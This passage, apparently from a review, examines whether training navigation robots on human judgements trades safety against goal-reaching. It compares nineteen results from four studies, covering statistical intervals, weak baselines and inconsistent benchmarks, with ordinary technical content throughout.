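This method has no explicit weight or limit for safety, but the share of crash data has a similar effect. Crashes made up 10% of the recordings but only 1.5% of the samples used to train the value estimates. Wang and colleagues kept the share low so that the robot would not become too cautious.

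## Whether safer navigation costs goal-reaching

In most published comparisons, training on human judgements made a robot both safer and more likely to reach its goal. But about half of the comparisons could not have shown a trade-off, because the robot almost never timed out, so when it avoided a collision it almost always reached its goal. A trade-off appeared in three out of ten of the comparisons that could have shown one.

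### Nineteen comparisons from four studies

The robot, the crowd and the definition of success stay the same only when the comparison is within one study. Four studies of mobile robots report both a success rate and a separate safety measure for a policy trained on judgements and for a baseline. Chen, Fu and colleagues provide nine comparisons, Seneviratne and colleagues provide six for CHOP, de Heuvel and colleagues' study of headsets and videos provides three, and Pang and colleagues provide one for RANGER. RANGER's judgements come from an engineers' formula.

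Changes in success and collision rates are in percentage points. For CHOP, contacts are collisions and interventions added up over 15 runs.

| Result | Feedback source | Baseline | Success | Safety measure | Runs per policy | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both better | SPLC's rule, IQL | Hand-written reward | +1.2 | Collisions −0.8 | 500 | Simulation |
| Both better | SPLC's rule, TD3-BC | Hand-written reward | +8.2 | Collisions −5.6 | 500 | Simulation |
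| Both better | SPLC's rule, CQL | Hand-written reward | +59.0 | Collisions −59.0 | 500 | Simulation |
| Both better | Human labels, CQL | Hand-written reward | +46.2 | Collisions −46.2 | 500 | Simulation |
| Both better | Corrupted labels, CQL | Hand-written reward | +49.8 | Collisions −49.8 | 500 | Simulation |
| Both better | Labels from first-person video | No preference reward | +0.1 | Collisions −0.3 | 1,000 | Simulation |
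| Both better | Engineers' formula, RANGER | Policy before tuning | +5.8 | Collisions −10.3 | 600 | Simulation |
| Both better | Human labels, CHOP-SFT, GNM | Recorded paths | +33 | Contacts 18 to 8 | 15 | Real robot |
| Both better | Human labels, CHOP-RFT, GNM | Recorded paths | +40 | Contacts 18 to 7 or 8 | 15 | Real robot |
| Both better | Human labels, CHOP-RFT, ViNT | Recorded paths | +13 | Contacts 14 to 0 | 15 | Real robot |
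| Both better | Human labels, CHOP-SFT, OmniVLA | Recorded paths | +47 | Contacts 11 to 1 | 15 | Real robot |
| Both better | Human labels, CHOP-RFT, OmniVLA | Recorded paths | +53 | Contacts 11 to 2 | 15 | Real robot |
| Safer, less successful | Human labels, TD3-BC | Hand-written reward | −20.2 | Collisions −6.0 | 500 | Simulation |
| Safer, less successful | Corrupted labels, TD3-BC | Hand-written reward | −3.4 | Collisions −0.4 | 500 | Simulation |
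| More successful, less safe | Human labels, CHOP-SFT, ViNT | Recorded paths | +7 | Contacts 14 to 15 | 15 | Real robot |
| Both worse | Human labels, IQL | Hand-written reward | −0.2 | Collisions +0.6 | 500 | Simulation |
| Both worse | Corrupted labels, IQL | Hand-written reward | −1.2 | Collisions +1.6 | 500 | Simulation |
| Both worse | Labels from headset | No preference reward | −0.6 | Collisions +0.6 | 1,000 | Simulation |
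| Both worse | Labels from video from above | No preference reward | −0.7 | Collisions +0.6 | 1,000 | Simulation |

Twelve of the 19 comparisons show improvement in both safety and goal-reaching, but several share a baseline and many of the differences are tiny. If we treat runs and contacts as independent, only eight comparisons differ on both measures by more than chance would usually produce (at the 5% level). Seven of them improved on both: SPLC's rule with TD3-BC, the three with CQL, the two with OmniVLA and, only just, RANGER. The eighth, the TD3-BC policy with human labels, was safer but less successful. Four comparisons were worse on both measures, but none of them is distinguishable from no change.

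FAPL and NaviSTAR are missing because Wang and colleagues show success rates only in charts. HALO is missing because Seneviratne and colleagues do not separate its collisions from other failures. HALO with IQL failed in 5 of 30 runs, so it collided in at most five. If all ten of DWA's failures in the glass hallway were collisions, HALO was safer and more successful than DWA over the three scenes. We can't similarly conclude that HALO was safer than the hand-written reward, because the robot using that reward may have stopped without colliding in most of its 24 failed runs.

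No comparison in the table uses implicit feedback. The studies that tried it on mobile robots either did not count collisions or did not separate them from other failures. The closest comparison is Kim, Shin and Jang's study of a simulated robot arm. Its results fall into three of the four groups, depending on the weight given to the brain signal, and the differences in collisions are well within the noise.

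### How definitions shape the result

In the tests of SPLC, every run ends in an arrival, a collision or a timeout, so the three rates add up to 100%. Therefore

$$\Delta_{\text{success}} = -\Delta_{\text{collisions}} - \Delta_{\text{timeouts}}$$

With TD3-BC and human labels, success fell because timeouts rose by more than collisions fell. With SPLC's labels, collisions fell by 5.6 points and timeouts by 2.6, so success rose by 8.2.

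If neither policy ever times out, success rises by exactly as much as collisions fall, so the comparison cannot show a trade-off between safety and success. This is true of all three comparisons with CQL, and very nearly true of the three with IQL and the three by de Heuvel and colleagues. The other ten comparisons could have shown a trade-off. Seven showed improvements in both safety and success, two showed better safety but less success, and one showed more success but worse safety.

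CHOP has a different problem. It counts a run as a success even if the robot touched something on the way, so a robot could in principle succeed more often by pushing through. The published averages show that this did not happen. If a success required a run without any contact or intervention, the baselines would have between 4 and 9 successes in 45 runs, CHOP-SFT between 16 and 22, and CHOP-RFT between 20 and 24. (These are ranges because the averages don't show in which runs the contacts occurred.)

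Counting contacts per run also penalises a robot for getting further. ViNT with CHOP-SFT is the only entry in the table that was more successful than its baseline but made more contacts, 15 instead of 14. It also covered the equivalent of 9.8 full routes, compared with 8.2 for the baseline, so contacts per route fell from 1.7 to 1.5. This correction is rough because the routes differ in length, but it casts doubt on whether the extra contact means the robot navigated less safely.

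The choice of safety measure can change which group a comparison belongs in. A robot trained with labels from headsets had slightly more collisions than one trained without them, but it kept 1.33 metres from the person instead of 1.25. If distance is the measure of safety, its policy was safer but slightly less successful.

Time limits also affect whether a trip counts as reaching the goal. A robot that keeps away from people can be slow, like the one in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* that took about 43 seconds to get through a kitchen. That trip is a success if there is no time limit, but it would be a timeout under FAPL's limit of 30 seconds for a crowd of five.

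Some studies average only over successful runs. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* does this for its comfort measures, which is reasonable, but each policy's average then covers a different set of runs. Chen, Fu and colleagues do the same for travel time. Their TD3-BC policy with human labels averaged 16.7 seconds, excluding the 154 runs that timed out.

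When Liang and colleagues used their model of perceived competence to adjust a real robot's movements, the share of time the robot stood still at corners fell from 47% to 11%. This average also comes almost entirely from runs that reached the goal.

### How much a few runs can show

The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true success rate after a limited number of runs. If the robot succeeded in a share p̂ of n runs, the 95% interval is

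$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96. A simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would give a range of zero width after five successes in five runs, as if five runs could prove that a robot never fails.

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 (HALO with IQL at the crosswalk) | 49% to 94% |
| 6 of 10 (VANP at the crosswalk) | 31% to 83% |
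| 5 of 5 (OmniVLA between the desks, either version of CHOP) | 57% to 100% |
| 0 of 5 (OmniVLA between the desks, recorded paths) | 0% to 43% |
| 473 of 500 (SPLC with IQL) | 92% to 96% |

The intervals for HALO and VANP overlap between 49% and 83%. The intervals for OmniVLA between the desks don't overlap, so five runs can be enough to show a difference when it is the largest possible. Most of the differences between CHOP's policies within a scene are one or two runs, which is far too few to tell the policies apart.

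With IQL, even 500 runs per policy are too few to show that the robot reaches the goal more often under SPLC's reward than under the hand-written one. It arrived in 473 runs with SPLC and 467 with the hand-written reward. The difference is 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points, a 95% interval from −1.7 to +4.1 points and a p-value of 0.42. If the true difference were 1.2 points, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 6,100 runs per policy.

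A paired test could be more sensitive if both policies faced the same 500 cases, because it uses only the cases where their results differed. If there were six such cases and SPLC succeeded in all of them, the p-value would be 0.03, but if it succeeded in seven of eight, the p-value would be 0.07. Chen, Fu and colleagues publish only totals, but with 27 failures under one reward and 33 under the other, the results probably differed in many more than eight cases.

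*Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) gives paired intervals for robots that follow written directions. Tuning with a variant of GRPO lowered one of its two collision measures by 4.3 points (interval 2.6 to 6.0) and changed success by −0.65 points (interval −2.6 to +1.3). So the robot became safer, and any loss of success was probably small. The complete system, which includes other changes, cut the same collision measure from 34.0% to 12.7% and raised the success rate by 2.1 points, though the interval for success just includes zero. This is better evidence than most of the table provides that robots can become safer without succeeding less often, because the intervals limit how large a hidden loss could be.

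All these intervals account only for chance variation between test runs. Retraining with the same method and a different random seed can produce a better or worse policy, and testing a single policy more times does not measure that difference.

### Gains over a weak baseline

A policy can improve on both measures simply because the baseline was poor. Suppose four policies have these invented arrival and collision rates:

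| | 50% arrive | 60% arrive | 75% arrive | 90% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2% collide** | | Cautious policy | | |
| **5% collide** | | | Balanced policy | |
| **8% collide** | | | | Fast policy |
| **20% collide** | Old baseline | | | |

The cautious, balanced and fast policies all have fewer collisions and more arrivals than the old baseline. But an engineer who switches from the balanced policy to the cautious one reduces collisions from 5% to 2% and lowers the arrival rate by 15 percentage points. The three policies form a trade-off frontier, meaning that any policy with fewer collisions than another also has fewer arrivals. A paper that compares only the balanced policy with the old baseline will correctly report that safety and success improved together, but it will miss the trade-off among the three policies.

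FAPL's results show the same pattern, but in travel time rather than arrivals. In a crowd of five, the robot took 25.3 seconds with FAPL and was too close to people 1.8% of the time. SARL, trained on a hand-written reward, was slower, at 27.3 seconds, and too close more often, at 13.7%. But APL, the version of FAPL without curiosity and demonstrations, was about a second faster than FAPL, at 24.2 seconds, and was too close 2.9% of the time.

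SPLC's lead over the hand-written reward also shrinks as the baseline gets better. It was 59.0 points with CQL, where the baseline succeeded in 36.4% of runs, 8.2 points with TD3-BC (82.4%) and 1.2 points with IQL (93.4%). The CQL baseline was so poor that almost any change would have helped. But SPLC with CQL had the highest success rate and the lowest collision rate of all twelve policies that Chen, Fu and colleagues tested, so it sacrificed neither safety nor goal-reaching compared with the others. There may be no visible trade-off because nobody tried to push it further towards safety or goal-reaching.

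To measure the trade-off between safety and goal-reaching, researchers have to vary the balance deliberately. When Gong and colleagues tightened and loosened the limits on their person-following robot, it hit fewer people only when it also lost its target more often. De Heuvel and colleagues' robot with adjustable weights took longer when it kept a greater distance, but it reached its goal in every run at every setting. It had to avoid only three boxes and one standing person. Whether caution makes a robot reach its goal less often seems to depend on how crowded the space is and how much time the robot is allowed.

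*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a trade-off frontier in more detail, for a four-legged robot carrying loose boxes. A single policy took as input the relative weighting of moving well and keeping the boxes in place. The researchers tested 21 weightings, with 50 trials of each at every terrain and difficulty level. When keeping the boxes in place received between 40% and 100% of the weighting, no setting beat another on both objectives. Four policies trained separately with fixed weightings performed close to part of the same frontier.

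A similar test of learned and hand-written rewards would show whether learning shifts the whole frontier, with fewer collisions at every arrival rate, or only reaches a different point on it, which an engineer could also reach by changing a weight in the hand-written formula. None of the four studies in the large table varied the weights of its hand-written baseline.

### Why published rates do not form a ranking

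Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. SPLC with IQL reached 94.6% in simulation, while HALO with IQL reached 83% and OmniVLA with CHOP-RFT reached 80% on real robots in different places, with different definitions of success.

Even the ranking of methods can change between papers. Wang and colleagues tested the same three older methods, all with hand-written rewards, in both the FAPL and NaviSTAR papers. The simulated space was the same size in both, and the figures below are for a crowd of ten and a robot with a 90-degree field of view.

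| Method | Time too close to people (FAPL) | Social score (NaviSTAR) |
|---|---|---|
| SARL | 17.2% | 31.3 |
| CADRL | 25.8% | 62.7 |
| RGL | 35.4% | 76.5 |

Lower percentages and higher social scores are better, so SARL is the best of the three in one paper and the worst in the other. The social score combines closeness with travel time and failures, which may explain much of the reversal. The papers also use different limits for closeness, 0.3 metres for FAPL and 0.45 metres for NaviSTAR.

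Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025), in *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking*, found this kind of inconsistency throughout the field. They analysed 85 papers published between January 2020 and July 2025 that proposed a navigation algorithm. (Their screening counts leave 78 papers rather than 85, so their percentages may be slightly off.) They counted 33 different measures, even after merging those that differed only in a threshold. One paper used nine measures, and five papers used only one. Of the 69 papers that used any measure, 36 gave no reason for their choice. Of all 85 papers, 38 had no measure of social behaviour.

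Only 53 of the papers compared their algorithm with someone else's. The most common baselines included ORCA and DWA, which long predate current learned methods, and the reviewers found only one baseline created since 2020. This fits the concern about weak baselines. Of 26 papers that claimed to beat their baselines, 22 used at most two measures or at most two competing algorithms, which makes it easier to come first on every measure. Eighteen papers acknowledged that an algorithm can't easily be best on every measure, and six of them discussed balancing efficiency against safety.

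Papers that report success and collision rates may count different events. In one scenario of *VLM-Social-Nav* (2024), success means that the robot reacted to a person's gesture, not that it reached a goal. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) reports active and passive collisions separately, and its simulated pedestrians can see the robot and step around it. The pedestrians in FAPL and NaviSTAR can't, so the robot has to do all the avoiding, and the same policy would probably have a higher collision rate in those simulations.

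Common tests would make it easier to compare results across papers. Francis, Perez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2025), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, designed a shared framework of measures for results from different robots, simulators and datasets. Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025), in *Social robot navigation*, ran existing methods through the same simulated scenarios, including corridors, doorways and intersections, and found that many learned policies did better than model-based planners in situations such as doorways. This is fairer than any ranking across papers, but it compares learned policies with planners, not learned rewards with hand-written ones.

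### Preference labels compared with implicit feedback

No published study seems to have compared preference labels with implicit feedback on the same navigation task. Kim, Shin and Lee cite preference-based methods such as PEBBLE, but they tested brain signals only against hand-written rewards, and on a robot arm. Vukelić and colleagues compared brain signals with key presses, also on an arm, but each key press judged a single movement as right or wrong. Candon and colleagues compared people's actions with button presses in a pizza-making task. Diehl and colleagues studied navigation, but their online participants rated how competent the robot looked, and the study included no policy trained on preferences for comparison.

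By a rough calculation, neither kind of feedback has an obvious advantage for the same amount of people's time. Akinola and colleagues' decoders labelled 1,000 actions in 25 minutes. A FAPL rater, who needs about 30 seconds to watch a pair of segments, could make only 50 comparisons in that time. But a decoder label that is right 60% of the time carries at most 0.03 bits, while a comparison that is right 81% of the time, a plausible figure for people comparing paths, carries up to 0.30 bits. The brain signals would then provide about 29 bits and the comparisons about 15. If the rater also had the 20 minutes that the decoder needs for calibration, the comparisons would provide about 27 bits. If the decoder were right only 55% of the time, the brain signals would provide just 7 bits.

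Akinola and colleagues' labels record whether one step left the shortest path, while FAPL's record which of two 15-second drives a person preferred. A robot trained on the first kind could learn to reach its goal quickly, and one trained on the second could learn to keep a comfortable distance from people, so the choice of feedback might itself shift the balance between safety and progress. Testing this would require training the same robot in the same crowd on each kind of feedback, with equal time from the people giving it, and counting arrivals, collisions and timeouts separately.
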